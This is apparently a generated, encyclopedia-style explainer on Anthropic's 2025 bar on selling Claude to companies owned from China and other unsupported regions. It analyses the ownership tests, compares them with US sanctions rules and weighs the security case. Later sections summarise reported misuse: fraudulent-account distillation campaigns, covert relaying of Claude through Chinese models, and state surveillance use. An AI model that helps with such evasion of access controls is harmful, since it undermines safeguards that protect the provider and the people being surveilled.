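# Anthropic's 2025 bar on Claude access for companies controlled from China and other unsupported countries

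## Who could buy Claude before September 2025

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells Claude, a family of large language models (programs that answer questions and write text and computer code). Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded the San Francisco-based company in 2021, and it launched Claude in March 2023. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies controlled by owners in China or any other country where it does not sell Claude, even if those companies operate in countries where it does. Until then, its rules had depended on where a customer was and hardly at all on who owned it.

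### What Anthropic sells, and through whom

Most individuals use Claude as a chat program on claude.ai or in Anthropic's iPhone and Android apps. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it offered a free version and four paid plans: Pro and Max for individuals, and Team and Enterprise for organisations.

The same release opened Claude Code to all customers after a trial period. Claude Code is a tool for programmers that runs in the terminal or a code editor, edits a project's files directly and can continue a task in the background. Anthropic (2025) reported that by August 2025 Claude Code's run-rate revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was more than $500 million.

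Businesses that want Claude inside their own software use the API, which lets a program send requests to the model and receive answers. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and the smaller Sonnet 4 cost $3 and $15. Customers may build the API into products for their own users, so plenty of people use Claude under another company's name. GitHub, the code-hosting service, planned to run the coding agent in its Copilot product on Sonnet 4.

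A business could buy API access from Anthropic directly or through a cloud provider. In 2025 the main cloud channels were Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The channel matters for any rule about customers because Anthropic deals less directly with those who buy through a cloud provider. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Vertex, the customer held an account with Google and paid Google at Anthropic's published prices. Anthropic received data on how much the customer used Claude but had no access to the prompts or answers. To cut a customer off, it had to require Google to do so.

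Resellers made up a smaller channel. Carahsoft, which supplies software to US government agencies, sold them Claude under a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted to federal purchasing. Agencies ordered from and paid Carahsoft but still accepted Anthropic's conditions. Nobody could resell Claude without Anthropic's express approval.

### The list of supported regions

All of these channels had the same restriction on where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), the version in force from May of that year, allowed customers and their users to use Claude only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". The contract for Vertex and Anthropic's contract for Amazon Bedrock contained the same sentence. By the middle of 2025 Anthropic had moved the restriction into a separate document, the Supported Regions Policy, and made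 compliance with that policy part of the contract. The 2024 sentence and the clauses around it do not mention a customer's shareholders or parent company.

For individuals, access depended on location rather than nationality. In mid-2025 Anthropic offered claude.ai only to people "physically located" in a supported region, and it told customers whose cards were declined to check that their billing address was in a supported billing location. By November 2025, users also needed a phone number from a supported location to log in, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A Chinese citizen living in Paris could subscribe, but the rules did not allow an American to use claude.ai while on a business trip to Shanghai. Anthropic also ran its help centre in Russian and simplified Chinese.

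When Anthropic first opened claude.ai widely, in 2023, its list of supported regions named 95 countries. A country's absence from the list did not necessarily mean hostility, since sometimes Anthropic had not expanded there yet. VentureBeat noted, for example, that Canada was missing. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed more than 170 places, including Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. It did not list mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela.

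China was never on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so the 2025 announcement did not remove it. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, a wire report from the week of the announcement, noted that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services. Anthropic said it left countries out because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The Chinese government also bans access to American chatbots. People in China who used Claude anyway mostly did so through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user's connection appear to come from another country. This also broke Anthropic's terms.

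### The subsidiary gap

A company can get around a location rule more easily by opening a subsidiary in a supported country than by using a VPN. For example, a hypothetical firm in Shenzhen makes warehouse robots and wants its programmers to use Claude. It cannot sign up because China is not on the list of supported countries, so it registers a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, rents an office there and hires twenty engineers. The subsidiary has a local address, bank card and staff. It accepts Anthropic's terms, or buys Claude through Google or Amazon, and its engineers start writing control software for the robots.

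The location rule allows this arrangement because the customer is a Singapore company and its users are in Singapore. The finished code can also go to Shenzhen, because Anthropic's terms gave customers ownership of Claude's output, and a subsidiary may ordinarily hand its property to its parent. The Singapore office would breach the terms if it lent its login to colleagues in Shenzhen, who would then be using Claude from an unsupported region. But the parent can get most of the benefit without sharing the login, by moving the work to Singapore.

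There is little 2025 reporting on how often companies got access through subsidiaries abroad. The main account is a Financial Times story, *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025). One person familiar with the decision told the newspaper that Anthropic was partly aiming at the growing number of Singapore subsidiaries through which mainland companies were getting US technology "with less scrutiny". The story also listed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the new policy could affect, but did not identify them as customers. Anthropic wrote only that companies from restricted regions kept getting access "in various ways", including through subsidiaries abroad. Neither Anthropic nor the newspaper named any of the subsidiaries or said how many there were.

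There is better evidence of Chinese companies using offshore locations to reach other American technology. In November 2025, The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* cited two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Many of those data centres have advanced Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China. This concerns hardware, not Claude, but as in the invented example, the companies put the work in a country where the restriction does not apply.

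A Singapore office alone is still poor evidence of evasion. Fortune (2026) described the city as often the first step abroad for companies of Chinese origin, including Tencent, Alibaba and Manus, which develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). Like other multinationals, such companies want foreign customers and staff. Manus also illustrates how ordinary it was for Anthropic to deal with these companies. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 in May 2025 included Manus's praise for Sonnet 4, alongside remarks from GitHub and the Japanese retailer Rakuten. Manus's Chinese origin does not establish who owned its shares, and Anthropic had no reason to ask under its rules at the time.

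### Copying a model, and running one without permission

The robot maker in the example only wants help with its software. An AI developer in the same position could want to use the account for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Its model can gain part of the stronger model's ability for much less than it would cost to develop that ability from scratch.

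Anthropic's terms already forbade customers in any country to use Claude to train a competing model without its approval. But Anthropic could enforce the ban only if it noticed a violation, and a subsidiary with a legitimate account looks like any other customer until it does something unusual. In early 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that many observers thought comparable to the leading American ones. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had improperly used OpenAI's models to train R1, the best-known accusation of this kind before September 2025. DeepSeek had not commented as of the September report in the Financial Times.

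R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and the developer has no practical way to stop them or find out who they are. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, and every request goes to computers that Anthropic or a cloud partner operates. Anthropic can restrict who uses Claude only because it has not released the model.

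### A contract and a law

Anthropic's regional policy is part of its terms of service, the contract a customer accepts in order to use Claude. A customer who breaks it can lose the account, and under the current *Commercial Terms of Service* Anthropic may suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes a breach is taking place. Disputes go to private arbitration. Breaking the contract is not in itself a crime, and no government has to approve the policy or changes to it.

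An export control is a government rule on which foreign persons or countries may receive a technology. It binds both seller and buyer regardless of their contract, and the state can punish violations. In June 2026 the US government imposed one on Anthropic. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off (CNA, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. Thorbecke's *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* (2026) argued that the episode let Chinese developers advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper.

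The two kinds of rule overlap in places. Apart from the regional policy, Anthropic's commercial terms have long forbidden customers to give access to anyone excluded by US sanctions or export law. A Singapore subsidiary under US sanctions was therefore already barred before September 2025, but the robot maker's subsidiary was not, because no law named it.

American law in 2025 did little to close the gap that Anthropic's contract left open. The Biden administration had imposed sweeping controls meant to keep advanced AI out of China. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for that market. But by September, the Financial Times wrote, it had added almost no new controls while the president sought a meeting with Xi Jinping. The existing controls worked much like Anthropic's list. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*,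 from July 2026, they rest on named entities and places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts on paper as a Singaporean business. Anthropic could lawfully have kept selling to such customers, but it decided to stop.

### The announcement of 4 September 2025

Anthropic announced the decision on Thursday 4 September 2025 in a short post, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). An executive had also briefed the Financial Times, describing the change as a move "to close a loophole". *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) relayed the newspaper's story for Bloomberg at 21:14 UTC that day. Some coverage is dated 5 September, including Bloomberg Government's fuller story, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), which went out at 5:06 UTC on Friday, when it was still Thursday evening in California.

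The change kept the list of supported regions and added an ownership test with a threshold of more than 50%. According to the executive, it took effect immediately, and it covered customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider as well as those who bought it directly.

Anthropic had ample funding and many customers when it announced the bar. Two days earlier, on 2 September, it had announced a $13 billion funding round, led by the investment firm ICONIQ, at a valuation of $183 billion. It reported more than 300,000 business customers, and its run-rate revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to over $5 billion in August. The Financial Times gave the valuation as $170 billion, which may have been the value before the new investment, since the two figures differ by exactly $13 billion.

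## How the ownership rule decides who is barred

### The September 2025 wording

In its September post, Anthropic barred companies and organisations from using Claude, wherever they operate, if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from a place where Anthropic does not permit its products. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

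Anyone with a company's shareholder register can work out whether the 50% sentence applies to it. The general sentence requires a judgement about who can direct the company, which a shareholder can sometimes do with far less than half the shares. Because Anthropic wrote "includes", the 50% figure is an example of control, not its definition. Companies above the figure are barred, and Anthropic can also refuse a company below it on the ground that it is controlled from China. Much of the coverage mentioned only the ownership threshold, as in the headline *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*.

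The general sentence covers only control that comes through ownership. A design studio in Lisbon, for example, might make 90% of its sales to one customer in Hangzhou. That customer would have a great deal of influence over the studio but own none of it, so on a natural reading the September wording does not apply. The same is true of a company that owes money to a Chinese bank, at least until the bank takes shares in place of the debt.

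Whether the 50% sentence covers a subsidiary depends on where its parent company is headquartered. Tencent and Alibaba are registered in the Cayman Islands, as many large Chinese internet companies are, but their head offices are in Shenzhen and Hangzhou, so a test based on registration would have missed their foreign subsidiaries. The nationality of the parent's own shareholders does not matter under this sentence. ByteDance has long said that international investors hold about 60% of its shares, but its London office still belongs to a company headquartered in Beijing.

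The ownership rule can have odd results. Suppose a British family owns a trading group headquartered in Hong Kong, an unsupported region, and the group wholly owns a hotel in London. The hotel cannot use Claude because of where its parent is headquartered, even though the people in charge are British. Nothing in Anthropic's post, which is about authoritarian governments, suggests that Anthropic had such owners in mind, but the wording covers them.

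### Which countries count

China is the only country Anthropic named in the post. The executive who briefed the Financial Times named Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples of "US adversaries" to which the policy would also apply. Some outlets then presented the rule as covering only these four countries, as The Decoder did in its title, *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

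The rule is wider than that because it applies to all unsupported regions, whatever Anthropic's reason for leaving them off its list. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the current policy as treating any country or region not on the list as unsupported, and counted Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the missing places. A trading company in Dubai that belongs to a Yemeni group is therefore in the same position as ByteDance's London office, though the executive did not mention Yemen.

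Anthropic changes which companies the ownership rule bars whenever it edits its list of supported countries. When it adds a country, companies owned from there become eligible without any change to the rule. If the rule had existed in 2023, while Canada was still off the list, it would have barred the foreign subsidiaries of every Canadian company.

### The restated policy of November 2026

Anthropic restated the rule a year later in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), a post of 8 October. The post announced a new version of the rules on what people may do with Claude, effective 12 November. Anthropic wrote that most of the changes were "intended to clarify existing rules". The post ended with a section on the Supported Regions Policy.

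Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet, described who cannot use Claude under the policy: people physically located in an unsupported region, companies registered in one, and those companies' employees, even when the employees are in a supported region. Companies elsewhere are also ineligible if people or organisations from unsupported regions directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake in them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) gave a slightly different paraphrase, in which a company is ineligible if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there "own a majority stake in it or control it".

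These descriptions are more explicit than the September 2025 post on three points, one of which is individual owners. The 50% sentence of 2025 mentioned only companies as owners, while the 2026 policy also mentions people. The general sentence of 2025 could already cover an individual owner in Shenzhen, since a person can also control a company, but readers had to infer this.

Another is control without a majority stake. The 2025 post tied control to "ownership structures", but EconoTimes, in its paraphrase, listed control as a separate ground from majority ownership. The difference could matter if a Chinese company owns 20% of a Dublin business and can appoint most of its directors by contract.

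The 2026 policy is also more explicit about where a company is registered and about its staff. Suppose a German carmaker wholly owns a subsidiary in Shanghai. The September 2025 ownership rule does not apply to the subsidiary, because its owner is German. Only the older location rule stopped its staff from using Claude in Shanghai, and an engineer who spent six months in Munich would have been in a supported region. Under the 2026 policy, as Meduza described it, the subsidiary is ineligible because it is registered in China, and the engineer is ineligible even while in Munich.

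It is less clear how far the condition on employees extends. Meduza and Sputnik both wrote that it applies to the staff of such companies wherever they are. Taken literally, that would stop an accountant in Belgrade who works for a Moscow bank from paying for Claude to plan a holiday. A report on a "tightening" of the rules in the Russian business daily Kommersant, *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), described the restriction as one on organisations, which applies regardless of where their staff are or what citizenship they hold. On that reading, the rule would not bar the accountant's private subscription. A restriction on organisations fits the purpose of the rule better, because Anthropic's worry in its 2025 post was about what companies might do with Claude for their governments.

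The policy applies to every way of buying Claude, including through resellers, as Kommersant noted. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind both "Customer and its Users", so the ownership rule covers users as well as direct customers. For example, if an eligible company in Boston builds a contract-review program on the API and sells it to ByteDance's London office, it has an ineligible user. The company therefore has a reason to ask who owns its customers.

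### Why November's reports of a new ban were wrong

On 11 November 2026, the day before the policy took effect, Telegram channels and Russian news outlets began reporting that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, including those working abroad. State media carried the story the next day. In *Anthropic закрыла доступ к Claude для бизнеса, связанного с Россией*, published on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, Telyashev (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a complete ban for companies from Russia, China and several other countries. Sputnik also described the ban as complete.

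Meduza compared the 12 May 2026 version of the Supported Regions page with the November version and found the two lists of countries identical. It concluded that the page had not changed and that the rule dated from 2025.

Comparing the lists proves that no country gained or lost access in November. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the policy stayed the same, because Anthropic headed this part of its October post "Clarifying our Supported Regions Policy", which suggests at least some new wording. Even without the comparison, the September 2025 post shows that the ban on Russian-controlled companies was not new. It had already closed Claude to them "regardless of where they operate", because Russia was not a supported region, and the executive had named Russia at the time.

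Telyashev's report contained a more specific error. Citing the state news agency RIA Novosti, it said businesses had until then been able to keep using Claude by moving their teams or formally changing jurisdiction. Companies may well have done so, but a Russian-owned company that re-registered in Cyprus, for example, had been in breach of Anthropic's terms since September 2025, because re-registering does not change who owns it. Kommersant also presented the corporate control test as the key change, although it added that Anthropic called the document a clarification.

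Kommersant also reported that Anthropic attributed the tightening to its preparations for a stock market listing and a need to clear its revenue of customers who break the regional policy. Neither Meduza nor EconoTimes reported this explanation. A listing might explain stricter enforcement, but it cannot explain a rule that was already 14 months old. Some users reported new identity checks in the same week, which probably made the news of a ban easier to believe.

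### Five ownership cases

The rule's wording is easiest to judge by applying it to particular companies. The five examples below are invented, apart from Tencent's name. Each share carries one vote unless otherwise stated.

If an electronics maker in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin, there are two common ways to measure the Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the Dublin firm. One is to multiply the percentages, which gives 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%, less than half. The other is to count the full 60%, because the Shenzhen company can outvote all the other owners of the Singapore company, which can outvote all the other owners of the Dublin firm.

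Anthropic wrote "directly or indirectly" in 2025 without saying how to calculate indirect ownership, and press accounts of the 2026 policy do not mention a method. The Dublin firm cannot use Claude either way. Even if multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company only 36%, below the 50% threshold, it still decides who runs the Dublin firm, so the general sentence about control applies. Multiplying stakes is a poor guide to control. In a chain of three 51% stakes, the top company's share of the profits is about 13%, but it still controls every company below it.

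The choice of method matters in other structures. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 45% of the Dublin firm directly, and also 40% of the holding company, which owns the remaining 55%. Multiplying and adding gives

45% + (40% × 55%) = 45% + 22% = 67%.

Counting only stakes held through majority-owned companies gives the Shenzhen company 45% of the Dublin firm, because it does not control the holding company. The holding company's other shareholders do, if they vote together, and its 55% stake gives them control of the Dublin firm too. Multiplying the stakes along the chain makes the firm ineligible, even though nobody in China can run it. Anthropic would have to choose between the two methods. Its stated concern is control, which favours the first, but customers cannot be sure from the wording that Anthropic would use it.

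A French chemicals group and a Chinese battery maker each own 50% of a factory company in Hungary. The 2025 threshold is more than 50%, and the 2026 accounts refer to a majority, so the Chinese partner's stake does not meet it. If that partner bought one more share, the factory company would immediately become ineligible.

With half the votes, the Chinese battery maker can block any decision but cannot force one through, and Anthropic did not settle in its 2025 post whether a veto counts as control. Anthropic would need to read the partners' agreement to know, since the answer could depend on its details. If the battery maker picks the chairman, and the chairman has the casting vote, then the battery maker has control in any ordinary sense. If the French group appoints the management and the battery maker mostly collects dividends, it probably does not.

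**An American start-up with a 30% Tencent stake** is a common case, and the stake is far below the threshold. If the founders hold 45% and American funds hold the other 25%, Tencent cannot win a vote alone, and the start-up is most likely eligible. But if the other 70% is scattered among hundreds of employees and small investors who rarely vote, Tencent will often win with its 30%. It might also have negotiated the right to appoint three of the five directors. In either case, the start-up could be barred under the general sentence.

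Suppose a Beijing venture fund holds another 25% of the start-up, bringing the Chinese stakes to 55%. Anthropic wrote of ownership by "companies", in the plural, so the natural reading is that their stakes count together, though it did not say so outright. The total would be the same if the second investor were a company in Minsk, since Belarus is also unsupported, even though Tencent and a Belarusian company would have no particular reason to vote alike. If the stakes are added together, the start-up is ineligible, but it is hard to say that anyone controls it.

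If a Chinese citizen owns 80% of a Singapore company, she clearly controls it, and whether the company can use Claude depends on where she lives. If she lives in Shenzhen, the company is barred under the general sentence of the 2025 rule because it is controlled from an unsupported region. It is also barred under the 2026 policy because a person in that region owns the majority of it.

If she has lived in Singapore for 15 years, the answer depends on the exact wording. EconoTimes' paraphrase refers to people or organisations "there", meaning in the unsupported region, where she does not live. Meduza wrote of people "from" unsupported regions, which could mean either residence or origin, and its English text is a translation from Russian. Telyashev wrote of companies that citizens of unsupported states own or control, which would include hers, but his report is the weakest evidence of the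 three because it got other things wrong. A second EconoTimes article, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), again described the test as control from unsupported areas.

Location also fits the 2025 post better, since the post refers to control "from jurisdictions" and does not mention citizenship. On that reading she may use Claude. This reading matters a lot because entrepreneurs who left China for Singapore own many companies there. It could also let an owner get around the rule by moving to Singapore on paper while still running the business from Shenzhen, because Anthropic would have trouble telling her apart from someone who had really left.

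The rule does not bar a Chinese citizen who works in Munich for an engineering company whose shareholders are all German. He is in a supported region, his employer is registered in one, and nobody in an unsupported region owns or controls the company. A German citizen who works for the Munich branch of a Shenzhen company, however, is not eligible to use Claude at work.

Anthropic may not enforce the rule as worded. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport in an identity check, while others kept theirs. If Anthropic closed accounts because of the passport alone, it went beyond the policy as Meduza and EconoTimes described it.

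The outcome is therefore clear from the text for the chain of majority holdings and the employee in Munich, and for the Singapore company if its owner lives in China. Anthropic has to use its judgement on the joint venture, the Tencent stake and the owner who has emigrated.

### Two government tests

The US government has its own ownership tests, which are older or more detailed than Anthropic's. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, keeps a list of blocked persons, meaning people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. Under guidance OFAC issued in August 2014, a company is also blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed.

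The Treasury's threshold is 50% or more, while Anthropic's is more than 50%, so the two rules give different results for the joint venture. If the Chinese battery maker were a blocked person, the Treasury's rule would block the factory company too.

OFAC has also published answers to questions about counting stakes that Anthropic left open. It adds stakes together, so a company is blocked if two blocked persons own 25% each, even if the government sanctioned them for unrelated reasons. For indirect stakes, OFAC counts a company's holdings in full if blocked persons own at least half of that company, and ignores them otherwise. The Dublin firm at the end of the two 60% links would be blocked. In the variant with a direct stake of 45% and a 40% share in the holding company, OFAC would count only the 45%, so the firm would not be blocked.

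The Treasury's test is narrower than Anthropic's in that it covers only ownership, not control. If a blocked person runs a company but owns only 49% of it, the company is not automatically blocked. OFAC advises caution in dealing with such a company and can add it to the list by name.

| Case | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's rule, if the Chinese owner were a blocked person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% held through 60% | Ineligible | Blocked |
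| 50/50 joint venture | Depends on who has control | Blocked |
| 30% Tencent stake | Probably eligible, unless Tencent has control | Not blocked |
| 80% owned by a Chinese citizen | Ineligible if she lives in China; probably eligible if not | Blocked, wherever she lives |
| Chinese citizen at a German firm | Eligible | Not affected |

The Commerce Department introduced its own ownership test 25 days after Anthropic did. Its Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, software and technology. For years these restrictions, like Anthropic's old terms, did not automatically cover subsidiaries. On 29 September 2025 the bureau issued a rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, that extended them to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities.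 The rule also covered companies owned by those on a separate list of military users and by certain sanctioned persons.

The bureau took its method largely from the Treasury, including the threshold and the adding up of stakes, but it is stricter when ownership is unclear. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question or apply for a licence before shipping. A significant minority stake does not trigger the restrictions by itself, but the exporter must treat it as a warning sign and look into it. Anthropic's post has no equivalent middle category for investments like Tencent's.

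The largest difference is that both government tests depend on named owners, while Anthropic's rule depends on a list of places. Neither government test would bar the Shenzhen robot maker's subsidiary in Singapore, but Anthropic's rule makes it ineligible because of where its parent has its head office. Of the three rules, Anthropic's affects by far the most companies. The government's rules are more precise, and probably have to be, because an exporter or a bank can face heavy penalties for a mistake and needs to know in advance how to count ownership stakes, whereas a company that misjudges Anthropic's rule loses its account.

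The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. After President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. The rule was to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless the department extended the suspension, so exporters have to check whether it did. Anthropic's rule was not part of the truce and stayed in force throughout.

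## The security case for the rule and the objections to it

No law obliged Anthropic to adopt the ownership rule, so the case for it rests on the company's own reasons. Anthropic gave most of them in one paragraph of the September 2025 post, which contains four premises:

- An authoritarian state such as China can legally compel companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services.
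- Those companies find it hard to resist, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.
- A company that uses Claude through a foreign subsidiary could therefore build products that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence agencies.
- Such a company could also use Claude to improve its own AI, for instance by distillation, and compete worldwide with technology companies from the United States and allied countries.

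Anthropic wrote that these things "can" or "could" happen, not that any particular customer was doing them. Barring every majority-Chinese-owned company also requires assuming that the group as a whole is risky enough, and its harmless members hard enough to identify, to justify refusing all of them. Anthropic did not argue for that assumption in the post, and most of the objections to the rule are objections to it.

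### What Chinese law can compel

People usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017 as evidence that the state can compel companies to help its intelligence services. Under Article 7, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation Tanner (2017) uses in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers question people, read files and commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings.

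On a broad reading, these articles oblige every Chinese company to help the intelligence services. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) described cooperation as a requirement for "all Chinese everywhere". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) similarly told American businesses that China's security laws require domestic companies and citizens to assist all security agencies, but it warned readers not to rely on its summary for legal analysis.

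A narrower reading of the law gives more weight to its qualifications. The duty in Article 7 applies "according to law", and Article 14 covers agencies only when they carry out intelligence work legally. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from Canada's intelligence service, likewise says the agencies can request help only when "operating within their proper authorities". The law does not define intelligence work. Tanner also found that the drafters had removed "enterprises" and social "groups" from the May 2017 draft's list of those who must help, leaving "organizations", party and state bodies, and citizens. Read this way, Article 7 is closer to a general statement of civic duty than to an order an officer can serve on a company.

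Tanner himself did not find the vagueness reassuring. No provision of the law allows anyone to refuse a request. The law lets the authorities detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, without distinguishing obstruction from failure to help. A company could complain about an improper demand, perhaps only to the agency that made it, but the law provides no way to suspend the demand or sue over it. American companies, by contrast, have repeatedly challenged intelligence requests in federal court. Where a company has no independent court to turn to, unclear wording mostly helps the official making the demand.

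Either reading therefore supports Anthropic's modest claim that the law can compel companies. How often it does is much harder to say. Anthropic cited no case of Chinese officials demanding a company's data or its Claude account, but the same law obliges organisations to keep intelligence secrets, so few such cases would become public.

The argument that China can compel companies to cooperate also applies to companies that are not Chinese-owned. Tanner pointed out that the law's duty on "organizations" is not limited to Chinese ones. A German carmaker with a factory in Shanghai has staff, servers and a great deal of money within reach of Chinese officials, who could press it much as they could press a local competitor. As Meduza described the policy restated in 2026, it excludes the Shanghai subsidiary, but the parent in Munich can still use Claude. If the worry is exposure to Chinese pressure,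 a majority-ownership test covers only some of the exposed companies.

### Whether the pressure reaches a subsidiary abroad

It is unclear whether a company registered in Singapore is an "organization" under Article 7. The American counterintelligence centre referred to companies and citizens "within China", while the Cipher Brief piece set no geographic limit.

Anthropic's premise can hold without an answer, because an intelligence officer does not need legal authority over the robot maker's Singapore subsidiary. He can go to the parent company in Shenzhen, which can instruct or replace the subsidiary's directors. This is a good argument for basing the rule on ownership rather than the customer's address. It also explains why Anthropic dismissed the "personal preferences" of the people involved, since twenty trustworthy engineers in Singapore cannot stop the parent company from giving orders.

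It is less clear what the officer would gain. The subsidiary has a login, a record of its conversations, and the code and documents Claude helped to write, but no copy of Claude. Some of that could be valuable, but a phone company holds much more about its customers. An intelligence unit that only wanted to use Claude would not need the robot maker's login, since unauthorised resellers sell access to anyone.

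### Evidence of military and intelligence use

In September 2025 Anthropic gave no example of a subsidiary whose work had reached an army or an intelligence agency. It has since published a good deal about Chinese state use of Claude, but little of it involves subsidiaries.

The earliest case came in mid-September 2025, within days of the announcement, when Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign, which is good evidence that Chinese state hackers want to use Claude. But it isn't evidence of what happens when an ordinary Chinese-owned business, such as a toy company with an office in Dublin, buys a subscription.

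The fullest evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers accounts Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Several belonged to people it linked to Chinese police or state security, who used Claude directly rather than through a company. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned the routine into an instruction manual.

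In one case, Anthropic found an operator using Claude to profile and recruit Uyghurs in Syria, and judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The same operator drafted bids and brochures for surveillance systems aimed at government clients. If that judgement is right, the company was selling its services rather than acting under coercion, and commercial interest in state contracts may be a more common route from Claude to a security agency than an order under Article 14.

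The case that comes closest to linking a commercial company's access with a military user involves Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests in a similar way, including some from engineers building a case management system for a city police force.

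These incidents support part of Anthropic's premise. Moonshot obtained access to Claude for its own business, and that access ended up serving the police and probably the army. But nobody seems to have compelled Moonshot to do this, and the military user apparently thought he was using a Chinese model. Moonshot also used fraudulent accounts, rather than an honest account held by a foreign subsidiary. It used 5,380 of them in one ten-day period, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. The older location rule had already barred Moonshot because its headquarters are in China.

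Anthropic also traced biological research to military institutions. In May 2026 its safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military research institute was to do the work. The request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Some worked at civilian institutions and others at military ones, in countries that Anthropic does not serve and did not name.

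All of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such use is. The same report gives a rough idea of that. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". Military work is probably more common at such institutions than at a consumer goods company.

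The US government has similar fears about future use. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, officials were worried about military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

### The distillation accusations of 2026

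The distillation premise has by far the most evidence. Anthropic made its accusations in three rounds. The first, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The next accusation came in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries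 out a task over many steps.

In its September report Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them.

| Announced | Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
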